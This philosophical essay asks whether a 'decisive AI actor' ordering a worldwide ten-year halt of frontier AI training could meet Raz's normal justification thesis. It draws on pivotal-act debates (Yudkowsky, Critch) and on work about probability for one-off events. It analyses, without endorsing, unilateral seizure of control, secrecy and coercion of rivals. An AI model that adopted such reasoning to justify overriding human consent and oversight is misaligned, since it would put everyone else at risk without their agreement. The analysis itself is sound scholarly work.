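# Knowing in advance that a decisive AI actor meets the normal justification thesis

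## The service conception of authority and the actor who acts alone

The service conception of authority is a theory in political and legal philosophy about what gives one person the right to tell another what to do. Joseph Raz developed it from the 1970s onward, and *The Service Conception* (Kirby 2017) calls it the most prominent and influential theory of legitimate authority. It rests on the idea that people already have reasons to do various things, often act on those reasons badly, and would sometimes do better if they let someone else decide. Owens, in *What Is the Problem with Authority?*, treats this as a plausible answer to the puzzle of why anyone should let another person settle what she is to do.

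Raz's examples of authorities range from governments to a chess club. Such bodies issue directives, instructions that, unlike advice, are meant to replace the subject's own weighing of reasons. They do this year after year, so the people under them can see how things turn out. Writers on the risks of advanced AI have described a developer, state or AI system that could use advanced AI to end, by a single act and without anyone's agreement, the period in which AI might cause a catastrophe. Unlike Raz's examples, this "decisive AI actor" would act only once, so the question is whether anyone could establish beforehand that it has the kind of authority he described.

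### Raz's test and the theses around it

The core of the theory is the normal justification thesis. Raz stated it in its best-known form in his 1986 book *The Morality of Freedom*, and a course handout from MIT OpenCourseWare reproduces the wording. One person normally has authority over another if the second is "likely better to comply with reasons which apply to him" by treating the first person's directives as binding and trying to follow them than by "trying to follow the reasons which apply to him directly".

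*Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* (Placani 2021) illustrates the test with a yacht club board that bans inflatable water toys from the marina. A member may not care about the toys, but she does care that the club runs well, and the board presumably knows more than she does about what the marina needs. If she will serve that end better by following the board's rules than by working out her own marina policy, the board meets the test for her on that matter. A member who used to run a harbour might do better without the board. The board's knowledge of the marina also doesn't entitle it to tell members how to vote.

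In 1986 Raz wrote "comply", but his restatement of the theory, *The Problem of Authority* (2006), uses "conform". Kirby explains that people conform to a reason when they do what it requires, whatever their motive, and comply with it when they also act because of it. A driver who slows down near a school only because of the speed camera conforms to his reason to protect the children, but he would comply with it only if he slowed down for their sake. Authority requires only that people conform to their reasons. Kirby adds that reasons, for Raz, are facts that hold whether or not anyone believes in them. A patient has a reason to take the medicine that will cure her even if she thinks it useless, so a directive to take it can serve her while she disagrees with it.

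Three companion claims fill out the theory.

The dependence thesis is about how an authority should reach its decisions. Raz wrote that directives "should be based on reasons which already independently apply to the subjects". The yacht club's board should therefore consider what the members' interest in a well-run marina requires, not what would please the treasurer. Placani notes that Raz allows an authority to make concessions to other considerations, such as the needs of a bureaucracy, provided that it acts primarily for its subjects' reasons.

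According to the pre-emption thesis, a directive replaces some of the subject's own reasons and is "not to be added to all other relevant reasons" (Raz, quoted in Himma, 2007, *Just 'cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right to tell me what to do*). Raz compared this with a court's judgment, after which the parties may not argue the case again. The member who thinks an inflatable slide would be harmless fun may be right, but she must no longer act on that thought. She keeps all her reasons on matters outside the board's jurisdiction.

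The independence condition rules out authority over matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. For example, an aunt with good judgment might pick a better husband for her niece than the niece would, but the niece should still choose. Kirby traces the condition to the value of autonomy, since people partly create what is valuable in their lives by making their own decisions. The condition is easy to meet for decisions about water toys, though Placani grants that it might fail for a member for whom that decision was an important exercise of autonomy.

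Raz held that an authority can meet the normal justification thesis and the independence condition and still lack legitimacy, and many critics think the theory leaves out something essential. Hershovitz argues in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* that the thesis does not capture when a democratic authority is legitimate. Others, whom Raz answers in the 2006 article, believe political authority presupposes a special bond between rulers and ruled. *Against Deference to Authority* argues against pre-emption. It claims that an automatic habit of obeying the state, which people can break when obedience looks badly wrong, would probably produce better outcomes than strict deference, so a theory that justifies authority by its results cannot justify the deference.

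None of these objections helps a decisive AI actor. It has no electorate and no bond with the people it would direct, and it gives its order once, before anyone could form a habit of obeying it. Raz's test is about the most favorable one available to it, because Raz gives consent only a small role in legitimacy. Kirby reports that, on Raz's view, consent can legitimize a regime that already nearly meets the conditions, but otherwise mainly expresses an attitude toward an authority whose legitimacy rests on other grounds. An actor that asked for nobody's consent could therefore still be legitimate.

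### Pivotal acts

The idea of such an actor comes from the field of AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. The field calls the decisive action a "pivotal act". According to the *Pivotal act* entry in Arbital, an online reference work on alignment, the term covers actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later", and by late 2021 researchers were using it for events that secure a win or make one drastically more likely. Curing cancer does not count, because it would leave the danger from AI unchanged.

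Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, gave the best-known argument that someone must perform a pivotal act. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with at least the full range of human abilities. The graphics processing units (GPUs) used to train AI are everywhere, and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. Yudkowsky guesses that two years after the leading developer is able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If the leader holds back, or builds only something weak and safe, one of the others will build the dangerous system anyway. So while very few developers have AGI, they must use it for some single large task that prevents everyone else from building an unaligned one. His stock example is "burn all GPUs". He says that he does not advocate this and offers it as a mild overestimate of the power such an act would take. But he insists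 that any AI able to stop every other project would be too powerful for weakness alone to make it safe.

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch (2022) accepts that humanity needs a large change of course and that nothing weak will bring it about, but he objects to a lone agent doing it. He thinks several states and companies could each carry out a part. He imagines a far more secure internet with a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters that would shut down any hardware that appeared to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, and a pivotal process if many institutions built it piece by piece. He also repeats a warning from an earlier post that a laboratory known to be planning to destroy its competitors' chips frightens those competitors, who then race harder to get there first. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Critch's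 network sounded less alarming than burning GPUs only because Critch had left it vague. The proposal leaves open who would run the emitters and what they would do to a country that refused monitoring.

*AGI Ruin* is about survival and not about the right to rule. Still, a defender of pivotal acts who knew Raz's work could build an argument for authority out of it quite easily:

1. Every laboratory, chip owner and government has a very weighty reason to help prevent a catastrophe from AI.
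2. Left to their own judgment, under competition, they will probably act badly on that reason.
3. If they follow the directives of the one actor able to stop everybody, they will act on it better.
4. So, unless the matter is one that they ought to decide for themselves, that actor has authority over them.

The argument doesn't require the actor to be good at much. Yudkowsky writes that he would accept an AGI able to carry out a pivotal task if its chance of killing more than a billion people were below fifty percent. He would accept such a high risk because he thinks AI will almost certainly kill everyone by default. The normal justification thesis is also comparative, so an authority that is bad in absolute terms can meet it if its subjects would do worse on their own.

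### An order to halt for ten years

Suppose an actor can stop all frontier AI training (the training of the most capable systems) worldwide for ten years. It orders rival laboratories to end their training runs, chip owners to withdraw their hardware from such work, and governments to enforce the halt at home and not interfere with the actor. The actor claims that without the halt someone will soon build a system that kills or permanently disempowers humanity, and that ten years is long enough to learn how to build equally capable systems safely.

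The order is essential to the case, because an actor that only burned the chips would give nobody a directive to follow. The actor's ability to enforce the order does not determine whether it has authority. Kirby stresses that Raz's theory is about authority by right; the threat of punishment may give people a further reason to obey, but it cannot make the command legitimate.

Whether a ten-year halt counts as a pivotal act is open to dispute. The forum post *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* objects to stretching the term to cover anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. Arbital, however, lists preventing all hostile superintelligences as a potential pivotal act, and says that in the nice case this would be only temporary. It seems sensible to call a halt pivotal if the world comes out of it with much better odds than before. The actor's claim then depends on being right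 about both the current danger and how researchers and governments will use a ten-year halt they did not ask for.

### What someone would have to know

Raz gives no formula, but a rough one helps to show the parts of his comparison. Take a single subject, say a rival laboratory, and list the reasons it has. Let w be the weight of a reason, u the probability that the laboratory acts as that reason requires when it judges for itself, and f the probability that it does so when it follows the order. If reasons fit on a common scale (a large assumption), the actor meets the thesis for this laboratory when

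w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … > w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + …

Applying the thesis therefore requires knowing which reasons the laboratory has and how much each weighs, how well the laboratory would conform to them on its own, and how well it would conform to them by following the AI's directives.

An example with invented numbers shows how narrow the margin between passing and failing may be. Suppose the laboratory has a reason of weight 20 to help prevent a catastrophe and a reason of weight 1 to bring forward the medical benefits of AI. Unaided, it does what the first reason requires with probability 0.90 and what the second requires with probability 0.80. If it follows the order, the probabilities are 0.95 and 0. Multiplying each probability by the weight of its reason and adding the results gives 19.0 for following the order and 18.8 for acting unaided, so the actor passes. If the catastrophe has a weight of 15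 instead, the actor fails, by 14.25 to 14.3. It also fails, by 18.6 to 18.8, if the weight stays at 20 but the halt works slightly less well, with a probability of 0.93. None of these changes would matter if the gap between the probabilities were larger. Yudkowsky believes that the gap is enormous, but somebody would have to know that he is right about this to know in advance that the actor passes.

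For Raz, reasons are facts that people can get wrong, so nobody can determine their weights by surveying what laboratories and governments want. Kirby adds that, on Raz's view, all such reasons derive from what is valuable. Determining the weights therefore requires knowing how bad it would be to lose ten years of AI progress, how bad a catastrophe would be, and how much it matters that a country governs itself. Self-government also bears on the independence condition, since a government might say that whether to live with advanced AI is the sort of question its people should decide for themselves, even if they decide it less well.

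The real disagreement between Yudkowsky and Critch is over how well the subjects would conform to their reasons unaided. Unaided subjects can still cooperate. A government that tries to follow its own reasons directly can negotiate a treaty, and a laboratory can join an industry agreement. If Critch's distributed process would work, subjects do fairly well on their own and the actor has little service to offer. If Yudkowsky is right that restraint by the big developers only brings a short delay, they do terribly. Critch's warning about racing makes their unaided conformity even harder to measure. If the actor's preparations have frightened its rivals into recklessness, those rivals will conform badly to their reasons when it gives its order, and the actor will look better by comparison because it is rescuing them from a race it helped to cause.

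The actor's best argument that its subjects would conform better to their reasons by following it is that it can coordinate them, not that it is wiser. A laboratory that stops alone hands its lead to a competitor, so all of its options may be poor however good its judgment is. An order that stops everyone at once gives it an option it could not get by thinking harder. Ordinary traffic rules provide the same kind of service. But this shows only that halting together is better than halting alone. Whether everyone should halt at all, for ten years, under this actor, depends on whether the actor has judged the danger correctly and whether its own AI will do what it intends. The actor would not get a thousand failed tries at this, a point Yudkowsky makes about burning GPUs.

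All of this concerns what anyone can know, which is separate from whether the halt would be good. The order might save the world even though nobody had adequate grounds for thinking so when it was given, and an order supported by the best available evidence might still be a disaster.

The parties who might know in advance that the actor meets the normal justification thesis have very different evidence. The actor has seen its own plans and the tests it ran on its systems, but it is judging itself. Its subjects, who include ordinary citizens as well as rivals and governments, must decide whether to accept its authority and may know almost nothing about it. Raz's later requirement that subjects be able to know who has authority over them concerns what this group can know. Outside assessors, such as independent scientists or inspectors, might be less partial than either, but they can help only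 if the actor lets them in and the subjects have some reason to believe them.

The rival laboratory also needs its answer on the day the order arrives, when it must choose between following the order and relying on its own judgment. Even after the act, people will know only whether training stopped and perhaps whether the halt did visible harm. They won't have seen the ten years without it. If no catastrophe comes, the order may have prevented one, or none may have been coming.

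## Whether Raz's theory requires that an authority be knowable

Suppose the actor that orders the ten-year halt meets the normal justification thesis, but the rival laboratory cannot find this out. In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), Raz held that a body has no authority over people who cannot know that it is legitimate, so this actor would have none over the laboratory. But Kirby argues that Raz relied on the opposite view elsewhere and must give up one of the two.

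### The argument from reliable conformity

Raz's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The point of being under an authority is to conform better to one's reasons.
2. A subject gets this benefit by doing what the authority directs.
3. She can do that reliably only if she has reliable beliefs about who has legitimate authority and what its directives are.
4. If she cannot form trustworthy beliefs about whether a body meets the conditions of legitimacy, any belief she has in its authority is haphazard.
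5. So an authority can do its job only if its subjects can know that it is legitimate, and a body whose legitimacy they cannot know has no authority over them.

Placani calls the conclusion the knowability condition. The argument depends mainly on step 3. A laboratory that obeys an order without knowing whether the sender is legitimate still gains if the sender happens to be legitimate. But a laboratory disposed to obey such orders would also obey an impostor's, so its success would be a matter of luck.

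For Raz, an authority is knowable if an inquiry suited to the importance of the matter would reveal it to the subject, even if she hasn't actually investigated. Placani adds that the more important the improvement on offer, the more extensive the inquiry should be. A yacht club member could probably learn enough about the board by watching the marina for a season and talking to other members. The actor that orders the halt claims to be saving humanity, which is about as important as an improvement can get, so the laboratory would have to examine the evidence of danger, the actor's own AI and the plans for the ten years. That might take many months, but the laboratory has to answer on the day. Because Raz's test is about what an inquiry *would* reveal, it is unclear whether an inquiry counts when the subject has no time to finish it. His reason for the condition suggests that it shouldn't,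 since a laboratory that would know the truth by next spring still has only a haphazard belief today.

Raz twice qualifies his argument with the phrase "special circumstances apart", which Kirby notes he never explains. The phrase qualifies the claim that reliable conformity needs reliable belief. A defender of the actor can't invoke this exception just by pointing to an emergency, which explains why the laboratory can't check but gives it no other way to conform reliably. Raz's own example of an emergency is the scene of an accident, where people should give way to somebody able to take charge because lives depend on coordination. But bystanders can see the wreck and can tell within a minute whether the person giving orders is making sense, so they have the reliable beliefs that Raz asks for.

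Kirby thinks step 3 is wrong as it stands, because people can conform reliably without any belief about legitimacy. A laboratory may stop training because it fears the actor will destroy its chips, whatever it thinks of the actor's right to command. Kirby suggests that Raz must have in mind people who set out to conform better and use authority as a means to that end. This fits Raz's comparison of authority with alarm clocks and speed limiters, which people choose to let decide for them. Raz says that someone who follows an authority keeps her ultimate self-reliance, since her own judgment led her to recognize it, but the frightened laboratory has made no such judgment. Kirby traces the idea to a 1979 essay, in which Raz wrote that reason never justifies giving up one's right and duty to act on one's own judgment of what ought to be done, all things considered. As far as Kirby can tell, Raz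 never argued for this principle or stated it again.

### Where Raz upholds authority over people who reject it

Kirby divides the 2006 requirement into an actual part and a hypothetical part. The actual part is that the subject believes the authority meets the other conditions. This belief can be vague, as long as she would agree if asked. The hypothetical part is that a suitable inquiry would leave her with a justified belief that the authority meets each condition. She needn't be able to state all her grounds, and Kirby thinks intuition may be enough on questions such as whether the authority is acting in good faith.

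Two of Raz's other papers are hard to reconcile with either part. "Disagreement in Politics" (1998) discusses what a perfectionist government, one that acts on a view of what makes a human life good, owes to citizens whose views of the good are false. Raz holds that the government has authority over these citizens even though some of them may never accept it. He says that a constitution based on sound principles stays legitimate when some of its subjects mistakenly dispute it, and that Nazis and religious extremists are part of the reason everyone else thinks governments have authority. He adds that if people had to be able to accept a government's justification without abandoning any of their current views, probably no Western government would be legitimate.

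In "Government by Consent", Raz argues against any larger role for consent. Kirby points out that the belief condition would give consent an obvious use, because a subject's rational consent is good evidence that she believes the government meets the conditions. If Raz sees no use for consent, he can hardly think that belief matters. In the same paper, Raz imagines a government telling its subjects to follow its laws "whether or not you agree with them".

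Both papers are older than the 2006 article, so Raz may have changed his mind. But the article itself contains support for both answers. In it, Raz says that people value their capacity for judgment because its purpose is to secure conformity with reason, and that its value depends on its successful use. On that view, it is hard to see why a subject's failure to recognize a good authority should cancel its authority.

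Kirby finds no workable way to reconcile the two positions. Raz could drop the actual part and keep the hypothetical one. His remark that justifications are in principle publicly available, often through other people's testimony, supports this. A government would then have authority over citizens who reject it, provided that inquiry would lead them to accept it. Kirby replies that sustained inquiry has only hardened the disagreement on abortion, animal rights and religion. If he is wrong and inquiry would settle these disputes, then a government that acted only on reasons everyone could accept would have the same authority, and nobody would need Raz's theory to explain it.

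The condition could also specify a different inquirer. Raz writes that people of "normal capacities" can understand any justified principle. If this means average capacities, a government's authority depends on what the majority would conclude, and majorities can be wrong. If it means the capacities of whoever would get the answer right, the condition adds almost nothing, since there might be no such people among the subjects.

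Raz may also have meant that nearly everyone could "in principle" see the justification, even people who never would. Kirby imagines that Robert Nozick's libertarian theory is true and that John Rawls, its best-known opponent, studies it at length and still isn't convinced. One could say that Rawls would have understood if he had started with different beliefs, but by the same reasoning Kirby's dog would have understood if it had been a libertarian philosopher. Kirby suspects that Raz really cares about whether people are responsible for failing to see the truth, in which case Raz first needs a theory of responsibility.

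In discussing Rawls, Kirby says little about a distinction that matters for the halt, between having evidence for a conclusion and drawing that conclusion. If a juror hears conclusive evidence of guilt and votes to acquit, it would be odd to say that nobody in his position could have known the defendant was guilty. So one might read Raz as requiring that the evidence a subject could obtain supports the authority's legitimacy, whatever she concludes from it. Kirby would probably answer that this makes the condition trivial again. But he concedes in a footnote that physical barriers could prevent anyone from knowing that an authority is legitimate, and a decisive AI actor may well put up such barriers. Its plans and test results are stored on its own servers. The evidence reading might do little to limit an elected government that publishes its laws and accounts, and still rule out the AI actor's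 authority over a laboratory that has seen none of that material.

Kirby draws one more reading of Raz from a few pages of *The Morality of Freedom*. On this reading, the government has authority only over people who believe it is legitimate, but it may sometimes use force on the others, much as a private person may force somebody to respect another's rights. Kirby objects that people who reject the law could then never break it, so the state could restrain them but couldn't punish them for disobedience.

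He concludes that Raz must either keep the belief condition or drop it. If Raz keeps it, the service conception respects subjects' self-reliance, but a perfectionist government loses its authority over everyone who disagrees with its view of the good. If Raz drops it, the government keeps that authority, but Raz must admit that authority can require people to act against their own best judgment, including their judgment about who has authority.

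### Placani's three objections

Placani keeps the condition but doubts that subjects can satisfy it. Her main objection uses a distinction, which Raz also draws, between believing a claim and accepting it. To accept a claim is to act on it because one thinks there is sufficient reason to act as if it were true. In an example from Michael Bratman, someone believes that a tall ladder is stable but won't accept this until he has checked, because so much depends on his being right. Placani notes that the normal justification thesis is about how well a subject would do if she *accepted* directives as binding. She infers that a subject who knows that the thesis holds has a reason to treat the authority as if it were legitimate, but no reason to believe that it is.

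This objection seems to fail. For Raz, being legitimate largely consists in meeting the conditions, so evidence that a body meets them is evidence that it is legitimate. Similarly, someone who learns that a closed figure has three straight sides learns that it is a triangle, not merely that there is a reason to treat it as one. The thesis mentions acceptance, but as a whole it makes a true-or-false claim that the subject would conform better in one way than in another, and evidence can support such a claim. Placani could still appeal to Raz's admission that the two conditions are not always sufficient, because a subject might know that an actor meets both and be unsure whether something else defeats its legitimacy. This leaves a real gap, but a much smaller one than she describes.

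Her distinction does help describe what a cautious laboratory might do. Suppose that ignoring a sound order would do 100 units of harm, and that pausing for a day on a worthless order would do 2. The laboratory should pause if it thinks the order has more than about a 2 percent chance of being sound, since 2/102 is roughly 0.02. It would be accepting the order for a day without believing that the sender had any authority. It would also still be weighing the order against its other reasons, which an authoritative directive is supposed to stop it from doing. The same calculation is little help in deciding on a ten-year halt, because halting that long on a worthless order would do far more than 2 units of harm.

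The second objection is about the independence condition. Raz concedes that acting rightly and deciding for oneself are sometimes incommensurable, meaning that neither outweighs the other and they aren't equal either. In such cases it is, in his word, "undetermined" whether the subject is under the authority. Placani concludes that subjects then cannot know whether the condition holds, but the difficulty is worse than that, because there would be no fact for them to know. If national self-government and safety from AI are incommensurable, a government that the actor tells to stay out of AI for a decade could be in this position, and a longer investigation would not help it.

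Placani also objects that Raz never says what "right reason" is or how people can discover it. Subjects with different values and traditions will test the same authority against different standards. They may not know which of their reasons a directive has replaced or how much weight the authority gave them. She cites an argument by the legal philosopher Margaret Martin that under Raz's conditions subjects must keep checking whether the authority serves their reasons, while pre-emption requires them to set those reasons aside. Rabanos (2022), in *Autoridad, condición de justificación normal y test de legitimidad*, similarly questions whether there is any sure way to verify the normal justification condition.

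The usual reply is that people needn't know the right answer to know who is good at finding it. A patient can learn that her doctor is competent without learning medicine. This reply works well enough when success is obvious, as when patients recover. Placani answers that a subject needs some test of whether the authority delivered what it promised. In the case of the halt, rival laboratories could agree on every fact about the danger and still disagree about how many years of medical progress are worth giving up for a given reduction in risk. The actor's record could settle that disagreement only if the laboratories already agreed on what counted as a success.

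### Whether the actor has to know

Raz's argument is about what subjects can know, and it leaves open what the authority must know. In *Legitimate Political Authority and Expertise*, Peter (2019) takes up this question with an example adapted from the philosopher David Estlund. During an emergency on a plane, a panicking flight attendant yells random instructions that happen to get everyone out efficiently. The passengers did what they had reason to do, but Peter argues that the attendant has only de facto authority, meaning that people treat his orders as binding although he has no right to give them. On Peter's view, a legitimate authority must be able to identify the reasons its subjects have and direct them accordingly, or at least be ready to defer to somebody who can.

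Her verdict is right, but we can reach it from the service conception without a separate requirement of expertise. The normal justification thesis requires that people be *likely* to do better by following the directives, and random yelling wasn't likely to help anyone when it began. Kirby's version of the dependence thesis also requires that commands come from the authority's own attempt to weigh its subjects' reasons, and the attendant didn't try to weigh them.

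A harder case is an attendant who reads instructions off the airline's safety card without understanding them. If the airline has tested the procedure, the passengers should follow him, and Peter's allowance for deference covers the case. The leaders of a decisive AI actor might resemble this attendant if their AI drew up the plan for the halt and they can't follow its reasoning, but nobody would have tested their plan. Whether they had authority would depend on how good the AI's judgment was, not on their sincerity.

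None of this requires the actor to know that it is competent. A surgeon who underrates herself may still be the best person to operate, and an actor that seriously doubts its competence could likewise meet every condition that Raz and Peter set. But such an actor could have authority and still be wrong to use it, because issuing the order without good grounds for thinking itself competent would recklessly put everybody else at risk.

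Competence isn't sufficient for authority either. Peter discusses Stephen Darwall's example of a financial expert who tells you how to save for retirement. You would be foolish to ignore her, but she has no authority over you. Raz agreed in his reply to Darwall that expertise supports authority only when combined with something else, such as a need for coordination. On Peter's own account, the directive must also activate a reason that the subjects already had, as a law about which side of the road to drive on activates each driver's reason to do the same as the others. Where experts validly contest one another's claims, she looks for a different basis of legitimacy in people's accountability to each other. So however much the actor knows about AI, its knowledge only makes it a good adviser, and its claim to command rests on its ability to get everyone to stop together.

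### Who has authority on the eve of the order

Suppose that, for every subject, the actor meets all of Raz's conditions other than knowability, and that its evidence would justify people in believing this if they could see it. The table shows whom the actor would have authority over on each reading.

| What the reading requires | A laboratory that has studied the evidence and believes the actor | A laboratory that would believe it after looking | A government that has looked and still disagrees | A laboratory that the actor shuts out |
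|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual belief, plus an inquiry that would justify it | Yes | No | No | No |
| Only an inquiry that would convince this subject | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| An inquiry that would convince an average person with the same access | Yes | Yes | If average people would agree | No |
| Obtainable evidence that supports legitimacy | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| No knowability condition | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

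If the actor has kept its plan secret, every rival laboratory and government is in the last column just before the order. The actor then has authority over none of them unless Raz drops the knowability condition altogether. Existing authorities keep whatever authority they had, so a laboratory would still be under its own government to the extent that the government meets the conditions on questions of AI.

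The actor could gain authority on the other readings by publishing its evidence early enough for others to examine it. But a rival that learns of the plan might race to finish its own system first, as Critch warned. So the actor would have to give up either secrecy or its claim to authority over the people it surprises.

Authority over only some subjects causes another problem. The actor's best argument was that it could stop everyone at once. Suppose three laboratories know that it is legitimate and five don't. If the three obey and the five keep training, the three have only given up their lead, and they may have conformed to their reasons less well than if they had ignored the order. The actor would then fail the normal justification thesis even for the laboratories that believed it was legitimate. It can avoid this by forcing the other five to stop. On Kirby's reading of *The Morality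 of Freedom*, it would have to defend that force as any private person would, without appealing to authority. Its authority over the three would therefore depend on whether it was justified in coercing the five.

A laboratory might also receive orders from its own government that conflict with the actor's. Raz says that people who face clashing authorities must decide, as best they can, which is the more reliable guide. The laboratory can judge its government by its laws, courts and past decisions, some of them bad, but if the actor has shut the laboratory out, it can judge the actor only by the order itself.

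Without the knowability condition, the actor could have authority over all eight laboratories and every government before any of them had heard of it. The laboratories that received the order would have a duty to obey it, even though they could not distinguish it from an order given by an actor that was wrong about everything.

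## What "likely" means for an act with no precedent

Raz's thesis requires that a subject be *likely* to conform better to the reasons that apply to them by following an authority's directives than by relying on their own judgment. Members of the yacht club can estimate this likelihood by counting how many of the board's past decisions turned out well. Nobody has ever halted frontier AI training worldwide, so there is no such record to count, and philosophers disagree about what a probability is when an event happens only once. Even a laboratory that had read every file on the actor's servers would therefore have to decide what "likely" means.

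### Frequencies, tendencies and evidence

On the frequency reading, the probability of an event is the proportion of similar cases in which it happens. If the board's rules worked well in 45 cases out of 50, and members left to themselves would have done well in 30, then members are likely to do better under the board. An act that happens only once has no similar cases to count. If it is treated as a class of its own, the proportion is 0 or 1, and nobody learns which until afterwards. Some frequentists appeal to what would happen if the act were repeated endlessly under the same conditions. But nobody can observe those repetitions, and only the first could meet the same conditions, because one of them is that the world has never been through a halt before.

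On the propensity reading, a probability is a tendency of a physical set-up. A radium atom would have some tendency to decay within the next century even if it were the only one in existence, so a single act can have a probability too. Physicists know radium's tendency because they have watched many atoms and have a theory that covers the next one. The laboratory has no such observations or theory for the actor. The reading also gives the wrong answer about Peter's panicking flight attendant if the set-up is described in enough detail. Given where the passengers sat and exactly what he was about to yell, a smooth evacuation may have been nearly certain, so the passengers would have been likely to do well by obeying him.

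On the evidential reading, a claim is likely if the evidence supports it well enough. Juries reason this way about murders, each of which happens only once. The reading gives the right answer about the attendant, since nobody on the plane had any evidence that random yelling would help. However, different parties have different evidence. The actor's files might make success probable for anyone who has read them, while a rival laboratory that has seen only the order has no reason to expect it. If the thesis refers to the subject's evidence, an actor that keeps its files from the laboratory fails the thesis itself, and the knowability condition adds little. If it refers to the actor's evidence, the laboratory could fall under the actor's authority because of documents it has never seen. The thesis doesn't specify whose evidence counts. But anyone who wants to know beforehand whether the actor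 qualifies has to rely on evidence, because even someone who believes in propensities must estimate them from evidence.

### Which cases are similar enough

An insurer wants to estimate the chance that a fifty-year-old man who smokes and runs marathons will reach sixty. The insurer can use the survival rate for all men his age, for those who smoke, or for those who do both. Each group has a different rate, and philosophers call the choice of group the reference class problem.

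Alan Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the reference class problem affects every interpretation of probability informative enough to guide decisions, although people usually treat it as a difficulty for the frequency reading. He thinks part of the problem goes away once we accept that all probabilities are conditional. A man then has one chance of survival given that he smokes and another given that he smokes and runs, with no further fact about his "real" chance. The practical question of which chance to act on remains. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) similarly argues that calling a probability a credence, meaning a degree of belief, doesn't help until somebody explains which objective considerations should constrain it.

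The halt belongs to many reference classes. The actor looks fairly good among bodies that took charge in an emergency because they had the means and the knowledge. It looks much worse among parties that seized control of others because they believed only they could avert a disaster. One could also compare the halt with first uses of a powerful technology, or with bans that one country tried to impose on the rest. Adding detail to a class makes it fit the halt better but leaves fewer cases in it, until only the halt is left.

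According to *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025), statistical methods can reduce the reference class problem for many predictions made together, although they can't solve it for any one individual. That is enough for an insurer, which makes thousands of predictions, but a laboratory deciding whether to obey this actor cares only about the individual case.

### What a track record would have to look like

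Suppose the actor had already carried out n similar, independent interventions without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1 percent, the chance of that record would be 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5 percent at n = 299. So 299 successes in a row would put the failure rate below 1 percent at 95 percent confidence. This means that an actor with a failure rate of 1 percent or more would produce such a record less than one time in twenty, not that there is a 95 percent chance that this actor's failure rate is below 1 percent. With one failure, the same bound would require 473 trials.

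Engineers face a harsher form of this problem when they must show that aircraft software will have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) examined this requirement in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They proved that an observer who starts with a certain kind of complete ignorance, and then sees the software run for some time without failing, should give it an even chance of running that long again without failing. To give it an even chance of running a billion hours without failure, the observer would first have to see it do so for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Finding and repairing faults during testing brings diminishing returns, because the faults that appear often are removed first. In tests of one command and control system, increasing the running time nearly twelvefold increased the expected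 time to the next failure less than fourfold.

The actor doesn't need to be anything like that reliable, because Raz's test is comparative. If it only had to succeed more than 53 percent of the time to do better than its subjects, five trials without a failure would show this at 95 percent confidence, since 0.53⁵ is about 0.04. But even five similar, independent trials would be hard to find.

Littlewood and Strigini distinguish two errors. A sample may misrepresent the population it comes from, and the new product may not belong to that population. More data reduces only the first error. They ask whether building an automatic landing system is similar to building a system that flies the whole aircraft electronically, and answer that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software. Probably nobody has a better one for comparing a ten-year halt with, say, a successful response to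 a computer virus.

Independence is also less common than it seems. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. The programs failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs are harder than others. If one theory of AI risk guided all five of the actor's earlier interventions, a mistake in that theory could similarly leave all five looking fine and then make the halt go wrong.

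An actor with enough computers could simulate its halt a million times. Littlewood and Strigini noted in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that cheap computing has made very long software tests feasible, and that doubts now centre on whether the test set-up can be trusted. They also wrote that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system and the evidence, correcting readers who had credited them with a fixed number. The doubt about the set-up applies to a simulated halt, because the simulated governments would react as the programmer expected.

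### When the argument itself may be wrong

Without a record, the case for the actor rests on an argument, and Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why nobody should simply adopt the probability that an argument yields. When experts calculate the chance of an event X, they really give its chance on the assumption that their argument, A, is sound. The chance that a reader needs is

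P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

In an example from Ord and colleagues, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A careful reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance that the catastrophe happens if it is. The reader should then put the chance of catastrophe at about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. An error rate of one in a thousand is not pessimistic. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones do, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

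The same formula applies to the actor. The following numbers are invented. Subjects conform to their reasons with probability 0.6 if they judge for themselves. Somebody has assessed the actor and concluded that the danger is real, that its AI will do what it intends, and that people will use the ten years well. If this assessment is sound, subjects who follow the order conform with probability 0.95, and if it is unsound, with probability 0.2. Let q be the probability that it is sound. Following is better when

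0.95q + 0.2(1 − q) > 0.6

which holds when q is above 0.53. The 0.95 looks impressive, but the result depends mostly on q.

To estimate the chance that an argument is sound, Ord and colleagues divide it into theory, model and calculation. Here the theory might be an account of how advanced AI goes wrong, the model a description of how this AI and these governments will behave, and the calculation the arithmetic combining them. Someone who is 80 percent sure of the theory, 70 percent of the model given the theory, and 95 percent of the calculation should put q at 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.95, or about 0.532. The actor then falls just short, even though each part of the argument seemed likely to be right.

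A second, independent argument for the same conclusion would help. If each argument had a 30 percent chance of being flawed, and the flaws were unrelated, there would be only a 9 percent chance that both were flawed. But two assessors who have never seen a superhuman AI may well make the same mistake, as the programmers who worked separately did.

The example so far assumes that subjects do equally well on their own whether or not the assessment is sound, which is probably false. If the assessment is wrong because it exaggerates the danger, subjects are safer ignoring the order than they would be if it were sound. Suppose they conform to their reasons unaided with probability 0.5 if the assessment is sound and 0.9 if it isn't. Then q has to exceed 0.61. Yudkowsky's claim that AI will kill everyone by default is part of the assessment, so one can't hold it fixed while asking what happens if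 the assessment is mistaken.

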